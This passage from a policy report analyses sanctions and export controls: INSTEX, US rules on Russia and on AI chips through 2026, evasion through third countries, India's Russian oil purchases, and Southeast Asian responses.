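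INSTEX needed trade in both directions because it paid European exporters with euros from European importers. Without oil, Europe sold Iran far more than it bought, so INSTEX had too few euros to pay exporters, and governments never worked out how to lend it more. It completed one transaction, about €500,000 of blood-treatment medicine, in March 2020. In early 2023, its ten shareholder governments decided to liquidate it.

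The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) blames Iran for blocking the company "for political reasons". Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, by an early advocate of the scheme, puts most of the blame on Europe. Junior diplomats ran INSTEX at first, and officials in finance ministries and central banks were reluctant to help a project meant to weaken the effect of American sanctions. Both sides may have been at fault, but the lack of euros would probably have kept the channel small even if Iran had cooperated fully.

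### The Russia rule and the countries it spares

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States applied the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to a whole country for the first time on this scale. One version covered foreign-made goods on the US control list that were going to Russia or Belarus. The American think tank CNAS (2022) called this version "the Huawei rule on steroids". The U.S. Department of Commerce applied a stricter version to sales involving listed Russian and Belarusian military buyers, which covered almost all goods, including ordinary ones that normally need no licence.

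Unlike the Huawei rule, this one exempted countries from the new licence requirements if they committed to "substantially similar" controls under their own laws (BIS, 2022). A Korean company selling chip-based equipment to Russia would then be subject to South Korean controls instead of the US requirements. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but its government promised matching controls within days, and Washington added it in early March.

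The controls on Russia have come closer to what the convergence hypothesis predicts than any other American technology control since CoCom. BIS counted 37 allies and partners with similar controls, each with its own licensing officers and courts. The controls also outlasted the change of government in Washington in January 2025, and the EU and Britain kept adding to theirs afterwards. Most of these governments acted mainly because they regarded the invasion as a threat to themselves, and they would have restricted trade with Russia even without the exemption. The exemption gave them a reason to copy the American lists closely.

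The regulation's text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, does not exempt India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates or Singapore, although Singapore imposed some export controls of its own on Russia in March 2022. The other four had little to gain from an exemption, because their companies made few of the goods that the rule covered and their governments did not want to take sides. So the United States dealt with their companies one at a time. BIS can list a company anywhere that supplies Russia's military, and the stricter version of the rule then covers nearly all of that company's purchases of American-derived goods. In August 2024 BIS extended that version to "procurement entities" in third countries, according to the law firm BakerHostetler (2025).

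### Electronics through Dubai

Russian importers soon found new routes. The Free Russia Foundation, a group of exiled Kremlin opponents, calculated that the Emirates' exports of electronic parts to Russia rose more than sevenfold in 2022, to almost $283 million, and that microchip exports rose from $1.6 million to $24.3 million. Dubai has long been a re-export hub, with free zones where a trader can set up a company in days, and thousands of Russians moved there after the invasion. That history is one reason Washington later attached safeguards to the AI chips it let the Emirates buy.

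The United States and its partners drew up a priority list of some fifty categories of goods that Russia most needed for weapons, mainly electronics, and pressed other countries to stop re-exporting them. They also sanctioned individual traders. In April 2023 the United States sanctioned two small Emirati companies, one of which dealt in drones. In October 2024 it sanctioned 19 Indian companies in a single day. According to the State Department, one of them, Ascend Aviation India, had sent more than 700 shipments to Russia in a year, but the priority goods in them were worth only a little over $200,000.

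India's foreign ministry replied that, as it understood the matter, the companies had broken no Indian law. It added that the government was teaching exporters about India's export controls. India had a law against spreading weapons technology but had never adopted the American ban on supplying Russia, so an Indian trader could be cut off from the dollar system without breaking Indian law.

Sanctioning trading companies one by one was slow because a new company could replace a listed one within weeks. Banks were easier to target because they are fewer and last longer. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut off any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, even if the bank did not know what the payments were for. Banks could not reliably tell a payment for machine tools from one for washing machines, and many of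 them refused both.

The effect was quick. Turkey's exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier, and China's fell by about 16 per cent in March. Reuters reported in March that Russian oil companies were waiting weeks or months for payment, and that two large Emirati banks had suspended accounts linked to Russian trade. Russia's central bank estimated that the country's imports fell by 8 per cent in the second quarter, partly because of payment problems.

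The effect did not last, at least in China. Traders moved to small regional banks and paid middlemen, and China's exports to Russia in 2024 were about 4 per cent higher than in 2023. Russia kept getting much of what it wanted, but paid much more for it. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the price of controlled goods going from China to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for similar goods going elsewhere.

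The 2022 rise in the Emirates' re-exports to Russia is easier to measure than later changes. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data that year, so researchers rely on commercial copies of its records, in which a shipment that changes route can look like one that stopped. The US Commerce Department reported a 28 per cent fall in priority goods moving through Hong Kong to Russia in the first five months of 2024. Emirati officials promised to watch re-exports more closely, but the Emirates never joined the sanctions.

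### Friends as sanctions-busters

The Emirates had done the same for Iran, and they are a main case in the political scientist Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015), a study of American sanctions since 1950 and the countries that undercut them. According to Early, some governments support a sanctioned country at their own expense for political reasons, as the Soviet Union and later Venezuela did for Cuba. Far more often, companies in a third country take over the business that sanctions have left open, and their government lets them.

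Early finds that the second group included many American allies. Allies tended to have large, open economies with companies able to replace the trade that sanctions cut off, and they could expect Washington to forgive them. The Emirates hosted American forces and bought American weapons while Dubai's traders shipped goods on to Iran. Governments that depend on Washington for security may therefore not be the most obedient, because although they have more to lose from a quarrel, punishing them would also do more harm to the United States.

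Most of Early's evidence predates the threats against banks, and those threats seem to have changed the behaviour of allies most. Japan and South Korea stopped buying Iranian oil entirely in 2019, and European companies left Iran against their governments' wishes. His account of motive fits later events better. Dubai's chip traders and India's refiners could see a profit without sympathising with Moscow, and both worked from countries that Washington was courting.

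### Paying without dollars

Sanctions this wide give everyone a reason to look for other ways to pay, and Russia has found some. Before the war, it received more than four-fifths of its export earnings in dollars, euros and other currencies of the countries now sanctioning it. By 2024 that share had fallen to about a fifth, and most of the rest was in roubles and yuan. China's clearing system, CIPS, handled 175 trillion yuan in 2024, about 43 per cent more than in 2023.

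Outside Russia's trade, the shift from the dollar to the yuan is small. On Swift, the messaging network that most international banks use, the yuan's share of payments by value peaked at 4.7 per cent in July 2024 and had fallen back to about 3 per cent by the autumn of 2025. The dollar's share was close to half. The yuan's real share is somewhat higher, because Swift misses payments that travel only through CIPS, but these figures give no sign that companies with a free choice are leaving the dollar.

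India's experience explains part of the difference. In July 2022 its central bank allowed foreign banks to hold special rupee accounts for trade. In the year to March 2025, India bought about $64 billion of goods from Russia and sold it about $5 billion. If India had paid for everything in rupees, Russia's purchases of Indian goods would have used less than 8 per cent of them. In 2023 Russia's foreign minister complained that his country had billions of rupees it could not use. Iran had the same problem a decade earlier. INSTEX had the opposite problem, because Iran sold Europe too little to pay for the goods it wanted to import. The yuan works better for Russia because China sells nearly everything Russia wants to buy.

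Indian refiners began paying for many of their Russian purchases in Emirati dirhams. But the Emirates peg the dirham to the dollar, and Emirati banks need American correspondent banks as much as Indian banks do. When Washington threatened banks with sanctions in December 2023, dirham payments slowed too.

### India's Russian oil

Before the invasion, Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's imported oil. By 2023 it supplied more than a third, at a discount. The United States tolerated this for three years. It had joined a price cap designed to keep Russian oil flowing while reducing Russia's income, and India's purchases helped hold down world prices.

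In August 2025 President Trump imposed an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, raising the total on many of them to 50 per cent. On 22 October the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and gave buyers until 21 November to finish their dealings with them. Kpler, which tracks tankers, estimated India's imports of Russian oil before and after as follows.

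| Month | Russian crude, million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 1.6 |
| November 2025 | about 1.8 |
| December 2025 | about 1.2 |
| July 2026 | about 2.8 |
| September 2026 | 1.87 |
| October 2026 | 2.05 |
| November 2026 | 1.65 |

The tariff barely changed how much Russian oil India bought, although on paper it cost India more than the oil saved. At a discount of $4 a barrel, 1.7 million barrels a day would save about $2.5 billion a year. India's government estimated that the tariff affected $48 billion of exports, and the extra duty on those would come to $12 billion if trade held steady. But the tariff hurt garment makers and shrimp farmers, not the refiners who benefited from the discount. The government also called the tariff unfair, since China bought more Russian oil without facing a similar penalty, and giving way in public would have been humiliating.

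The sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil worked faster because they put the refiners themselves at risk. Refiners stocked up before the deadline, and in December imports of Russian crude were about a quarter below October's level. Reliance, India's largest private refiner and a big Rosneft customer, stopped bringing Russian crude to its export refinery. The government announced no ban. In February 2026 Trump removed the extra tariff under a trade deal and said India had committed to stop buying Russian oil, while Indian officials spoke only of diversifying supplies.

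The war on Iran, which began on 28 February, disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most Gulf oil. Outlook India's *Iran War Oil Crisis Explained* (2026) links record Russian oil sales to India and China with the resulting shortage and with an American waiver of sanctions on Russia. The US government now wanted Russian oil on the market, and India's imports of it reached a record in July.

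India's imports of Russian oil have since fallen, for reasons that have little to do with sanctions. Gulf supplies recovered, and combined imports from Saudi Arabia and Iraq rose from 1.03 million barrels a day in October to 1.61 million in November, according to Prokerala's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026). Russian sellers were slow to match Gulf price cuts, according to Kommersant's *Индия сократит импорт российской нефти до минимума с февраля* (2026). Russia's main export grade was selling above the Dubai benchmark, while Iraqi and Saudi oil sold below it. India's spending on Russian fossil fuels still reached a record €6.4 billion in October, three months after crude volumes peaked. Daily Pioneer's *India’s Russian oil imports hit record 6.4B Euro* (2026) attributes the record to a sharp increase in crude imports, but Kpler's figures show only a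 modest rise from September. Russia is still India's largest supplier, and Kpler expects imports of about 1.5 million barrels a day in December and early 2027, according to the Ukrainian news report *Мінус 40% від літнього рекорду* (2026).

India's refiners obeyed the sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil within weeks, then bought more Russian oil than ever once Washington relaxed its rules. India had never passed a law against buying Russian oil, so nothing restrained them when the pressure lifted. Companies will probably obey the chip rules more consistently than refiners obeyed the oil sanctions, because the best AI chips have no easy substitute. An Indian refinery that gives up Russian crude can buy Iraqi crude instead and loses only a discount.

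## US chip rules from 2020 to November 2026

The US chip rules first targeted one Chinese company, Huawei, and now extend to a data centre in São Paulo renting out machines it already owns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, their stated purpose is to restrict China's access to advanced chips, its ability to make them, and its use of the computing and AI that depend on them. Chinese buyers kept finding ways around the rules, often through third countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept extending the rules in response.

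### From one company to the Gulf

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei could still send its own chip designs to a foundry in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign foundry made with US equipment or software. In August it extended the rule again, to almost any chip made that way if Huawei had a part in the sale. TSMC, the largest foundry, had earned about a seventh of its 2019 revenue from Huawei and stopped supplying it in September 2020. The rule worked without a Taiwanese law because TSMC could not run its plants without American machines. It has stayed in force through two changes of government in Washington. It hurt Huawei's phone business badly, although by August 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a fairly advanced processor made in China.

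The October 2022 controls applied to China as a whole, requiring a licence to send it the best AI chips, wherever they were made, or the machines for making such chips. They also stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. A chip needed a licence if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia, the main designer, soon offered China a version of its A100 that exchanged data more slowly.

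The machines were a problem because Japanese and Dutch companies made many of them. American toolmakers had lost Chinese orders and wanted their foreign rivals to lose them too, as the convergence hypothesis predicts. After talks with Washington in January 2023, Japan required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment from that July, and the Netherlands did the same for some advanced lithography machines from September. Both countries wrote the controls into their own law and had their own officials administer them, but neither named China in its rules or copied the American controls on AI chips. Both were treaty allies of the United States with valuable companies to protect, so their response is weak evidence of what India or Brazil would do.

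The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) later built on this. The December 2024 package added two more versions of the foreign direct product rule and controlled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as summarised in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The new licence requirement for equipment exempted Japan and the Netherlands, much as the Russia rule had exempted South Korea, but it did not exempt Malaysia or Singapore, which also host equipment makers.

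The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had meanwhile extended the controls to Nvidia's slower chips. From November 2023, BIS judged chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), so Nvidia could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the connection between chips. BIS also began requiring a licence to send AI chips to most countries in three of its country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are all in D:4. BIS had drawn up D:4 to control missile technology, but using it for chips suited officials who worried that China would get them through the Gulf.

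India was exempt because of its place in the older export-control country groups. BIS had removed it from D:4 in 2011 and moved it to A:5, the group for close partners, in 2018, after India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. India's acceptance of rules on its own exports had therefore made it easier for the country to buy chips, although nobody had planned this.

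The 2023 rule also introduced an ownership test. As Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains, an exporter needed a licence if it knew the chips were for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company operated elsewhere. The controls now covered a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Johor, but not a Malaysian-owned data centre that rented the same chips to the same Chinese company. That gap stayed open for three years.

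In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to foreign data centres, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. An operator that met strict standards for physical and computer security could get approval once and then receive shipments without a separate licence for each.

### Three tiers

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule's obligations were to apply from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). For the first time, sending the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world would require a licence or a licence exception.

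The rule effectively sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies, whose companies could buy freely at home. The bottom tier held China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries, which could expect to be refused. The middle tier held everyone else, including India, Brazil, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and 17 of the 27 EU members.

A country in the middle tier could receive chips totalling 790 million TPP through 2027 under ordinary licences, equal to nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double that amount. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each company (about 1,700 H100s), did not count towards the cap. A company that met the security standards could apply to be a "national" validated end user, which would give it a separate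 allowance in each country, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

Approved companies from top-tier countries could build data centres in the middle tier without a licence for each shipment. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep half of their total in the United States. These limits were meant to keep the largest AI clusters in allied countries.

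The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was more than any published model was then known to have used. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. BIS again used a version of the FDPR, so US law would have covered weights produced abroad on American chips.

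On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". President Trump was in the Gulf that week, announcing chip deals.

### Eighteen months of guidance

BIS did not replace the Diffusion Rule until November 2026 and relied largely on guidance in the meantime. On the day it dropped the rule, it warned companies about Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei had probably designed them with American software or had them made on American equipment without a licence, so anyone who knowingly used them might be breaking US law. BIS first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, then soon softened this to a warning about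 risk without changing its legal theory.

For a middle power, the Ascend guidance matters as much as the controls on American chips. A Malaysian company that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's chips could turn to Huawei as a hedge, but the guidance makes that riskier, at least if the company has American customers or suppliers. The guidance is also an unusually clear example of the United States claiming a say over what other governments buy from non-American suppliers.

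In January 2026 Washington loosened the rules for China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider sales of certain chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Chips qualified only if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000, which included Nvidia's H200, at 15,832, but not its newer Blackwell chips. BIS required the seller to show that American customers would still have enough supply and to have every shipment tested in the United States before export. Sales to China could not exceed half of the seller's American sales of the product. The buyer also had to screen its remote users. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the applicant had to list any remote customers from China, Russia, Iran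 and five other places.

BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Penang. There is some logic to this, since the sales to China went through American testing and came with conditions that are harder to check in a chain of resellers. Still, a Malaysian official might wonder why Malaysia had to keep Chinese companies from getting chips that Washington was prepared to license for sale to China.

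In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified that the ownership test for Chinese companies abroad still applied. Some exporters had thought that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also suspended the test. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators that were otherwise obeying the rules to shut down.

It also did not restrict renting chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August an American agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

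### The rule on remote access

The November 2026 rule closes most of that gap. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

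In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised companies that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule narrows that position without entirely reversing it. The licence requirement still applies to the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send them to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company is considered to be from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

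This legal route treats foreign and domestic data centres differently because US export law counts moving a chip to a new use as a transfer only when it happens inside a foreign country. A Brazilian data centre therefore needs permission to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company, while one in Virginia does not. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

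"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, counted at one data centre or across "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites, each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But if the sites work as one system, the combined 14.2 million TPP requires a licence. The operator could separate the sites, or keep the machines that serve Chinese customers apart from the rest, which Morrison Foerster suggests considering.

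The de minimis exception does not apply here, so an American chip in a foreign-made server is still covered, however small its share of the server's value. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its customers, because the Department of Commerce does not think they pose the same threat.

Licences are available in principle, since officials will review applications case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements "contestable", an understandable view given the advice of 2009 and 2014. The government took no comments before the rule came into force. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the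 export control law of 2018 lets it skip that step. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the rule could still change.

### How many chips make 12,000,000

A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, using the highest result across the formats it supports. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Newer chips score higher because they process 4-bit numbers faster. These results use Nvidia's published speeds, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros that its marketing often includes.

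| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Complete systems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of 8 chips |
| B200, in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks of 72 chips |
| B300, in a GB300 rack | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks of 72 chips |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 2 racks of 72 chips |

The Rubin line uses Nvidia's figure for training speed. Nvidia's higher figure for running models would put a single rack over the limit. Either way, the limit is low for a commercial data centre, and because BIS fixed the number, each faster generation reaches it with fewer chips.

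It is lower still for anyone training a leading model. At 40 per cent efficiency, which is typical of large training runs, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model. A Chinese company could stay under the limit at many unconnected data centres, but it could hardly train one large model that way. It could still serve users from them, because copies of a finished model can run separately. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a digest of the same firm's work, Chinese laboratories may train at home and run their models overseas.

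### Who needs a licence now

The November rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and restored the older requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also extended that requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are not in those groups.

| | Country group | Licence by destination from November 2023 | Diffusion Rule | Licence by destination from November 2026 |
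|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Qatar | D:4 | Yes | Middle tier | Yes |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore | None of the three | No | Middle tier | Yes, unless the buyer is US-owned |
| Brazil | None of the three | No | Middle tier | Yes, unless the buyer is US-owned |
| India | A:5 | No | Middle tier | No |

India fares best, because an Indian company can buy Nvidia's latest chips without a licence if it has no Chinese parent and will not rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers. But this depends on the Secretary of Commerce, who can add countries to the list without asking Congress, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

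The US government says it chose the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule contains no country-by-country evidence for this. Without that evidence, a government that wants to get off the list does not know what it would have to fix. There is a good deal of public evidence about Malaysia and Singapore, but much less about Brazil.

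US-owned buyers in the listed countries are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore receive chips in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply and wait. The exemption can be defended on security grounds, because American prosecutors can reach an American parent company, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five growing markets. The limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to US-owned buyers abroad.

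The rule also affects countries that want to design chips. BIS presumes that an advanced chip is controlled, and foundries have fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement. A young chip company in Singapore or Abu Dhabi may therefore find it harder to get an ordinary product made than one in Bangalore.

The US government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the export control system. These penalties resemble secondary sanctions more than anything in the earlier chip rules, since a country could suffer for failing to enforce an American law that it never adopted.

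### Smuggling and rented chips

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that have reached China. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Court cases confirm that smuggling happens but cover only part of it. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

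Nanos and colleagues calculate a much larger figure, with restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts having ended up in China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

Some of the evidence of smuggling comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap is innocent, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, only the Chinese figures count it as trade between Taiwan and China. But a smuggler would use the same route, and Chinese customs officers have no reason to stop a shipment that breaks only American law.

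The category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. Servers arriving in China through Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, a price they think only AI servers can explain. This is good evidence that AI servers are taking that route, but it doesn't establish the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which also depends on private sources and on a model that SemiAnalysis sells to investors. Some of the servers might also contain chips that the US government had licensed. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands seems plausible, but it is too imprecise to show whether smuggling rose or fell after a particular rule.

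Renting is even harder to measure, because until November it was legal and nobody had to report it. Both the market and Nvidia seem to have reacted before the rule came in. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese use, and that a rack of B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

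The rule required a licence, but companies for the moment treated it as a ban, much as banks refused harmless payments to Russia in 2024. Nanos and colleagues relay a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship existing orders, and banks put loans for data centres on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the firm counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

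### A small agency

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025. By the end of the year, Nvidia was taking in that much revenue every seven or eight hours. According to CNAS, BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers visit warehouses and data centres to check whether the chips are still there. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications were waiting, the worst backlog in more than thirty years.

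Before the November rule, officers checked whether a server was in the right building. They now also need to know who is using it over a network and who ultimately owns the customer, and an inspector cannot learn either from a site visit. BIS will rely mostly on companies to check their customers and report honestly, as Japan relied on its companies before the Toshiba affair. The rule may work best on the operators least likely to cheat, because large cloud companies have a lot to lose and will probably comply, while a shell company set up to buy one shipment has no such incentive.

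This weakness gives Washington a reason to want help from other governments, because customs officers in a country like Malaysia can inspect shipments that BIS never sees. The threat to punish countries that tolerate evasion is one way to get that help, and the agreements that the Diffusion Rule offered to middle-tier governments were another.

### Was the Diffusion Rule a mistake?

Supporters of the Diffusion Rule argued that controls aimed at China could not work while other countries could buy chips without limit. They said a cap on each country would make bulk smuggling conspicuous and keep the largest clusters out of places where China might steal models or a government might later change sides. The AI company Anthropic supported the rule and wanted to lower the limit for small orders, because smugglers could exploit it by setting up many small companies. The caps were loose for most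 buyers, since few companies in Brazil or Thailand wanted 1,700 H100s a year.

The rule also let a government double its cap by signing an agreement, and let a company buy far more by meeting published security standards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the aim as giving access to buyers willing to accept safety and security measures. Suppliers of nuclear fuel had made a similar offer, which Brazil eventually accepted.

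Opponents thought the rule insulted friends and helped rivals. It put Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, in the same middle tier as Saudi Arabia and Oman. India was in that tier too, although it was in country group A:5 for every other purpose. Nvidia and Oracle predicted that buyers in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers, and Microsoft warned that American partners in the tier would conclude they could not count on getting chips. The rule was also very complicated, and the Biden administration left its successor to defend it.

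The prediction about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short run. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China, so it had few to sell elsewhere. The worry is more reasonable over ten years, because every middle-tier government would have known exactly how much computing power the caps allowed it, and governments spend money on alternatives when a limit is that visible.

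Later events have supported both sides of the argument over the caps. The flow of expensive servers through Malaysia and Indonesia that Nanos and colleagues found in 2026 is roughly what supporters of the caps had feared, although caps would have done nothing about chips already stolen or mislabelled. But the rule lasted only four months, and a system that other countries must plan around for years is not much use if the next president can drop it. The measures that outlived a change of government, such as the Huawei rule and the ownership test, all target China or Chinese companies. Policymakers in Washington agree on that aim but have never agreed on what to offer other countries.

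The replacement is not clearly more lenient toward middle powers. The November rule spares India and most of Europe, but Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, which previously faced a cap with published terms for raising it, now face a licence requirement for each sale and have no published way off the list. Morrison Foerster notes that the government also kept the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given the FDPR for advanced chips.

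### What the rules have to do with AI safety

Almost every provision since 2020 exists to deny computing power to China. The dangers officials cite involve misuse by an adversary. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists military use, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and human rights abuses among the Diffusion Rule's concerns, and the Department of Commerce gives a similar list for the November rule. A safety agreement would also have to cover models that their own makers fail to control and accidents in friendly countries. No chip rule requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report an accident. The January 2026 policy does include American testing, but of chips, to confirm that they are no faster than the seller claims.

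The control on model weights came closest to being a safety rule. A stolen model can help a terrorist as well as a rival state, and the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold covered the models most likely to be dangerous. But the control restricted only who could receive a model, and a developer could have released an unsafe one to the public without a licence. The November rule removed the control.

The security standards for validated data centres also have some value for safety, because they make it harder to steal a model from the building. The customer checks in the November rule might help too. Any agreement to limit or inspect very large training runs would require knowing who uses big clusters, and data centres from Jakarta to São Paulo now have to find this out, at least about their Chinese customers. For now they collect that information for BIS, and the rule gives their own governments no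 right to see it.

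## Southeast Asia: compliance and new national controls

Malaysia and Singapore were already acting against chip diversion when BIS listed them as diversion risks in November 2026. Singapore had been charging people over suspicious server purchases since February 2025, and Malaysia had required permits to export American AI chips since July 2025. None of the four Southeast Asian governments on the list defied the new rule, and Malaysia told its data centres to comply. Their own controls mostly serve to maintain access to American chips and have little to do with AI safety.

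### Malaysia disowns a Huawei project

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched an AI computing project that the local company Skyvast was building with Huawei. She said Malaysia would be the first to run a class of Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). BIS had warned companies about Ascend chips on 13 May. On 20 May David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the speech to justify dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, Fortune (2025) reported. The deputy minister's office then retracted her remarks about Huawei without explanation. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The trade ministry, MITI, said the project was "not part of any official or national programme", according to CRN Asia's *Skyvast's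 US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification*.

The project was small. Skyvast's first cloud ran on eight Ascend chips, according to the deputy minister's speech as reported by Developing Telecoms. CRN Asia puts the budget for the 3,000 units at $60 million, or $20,000 each, which suggests single chips rather than whole servers. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Skyvast's chip budget was less than 1 per cent of that, so it hardly amounts to a turn to Chinese chips. The episode shows that Washington could get a government to distance itself from Huawei within a day, although MITI disowned the project without forbidding it.

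### The permit rule of July 2025

In early July 2025, news reports said the United States might restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* (Chee, 2025) notes that Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) announced its own control about a week later. From 14 July, anyone exporting US-origin high-performance AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit.

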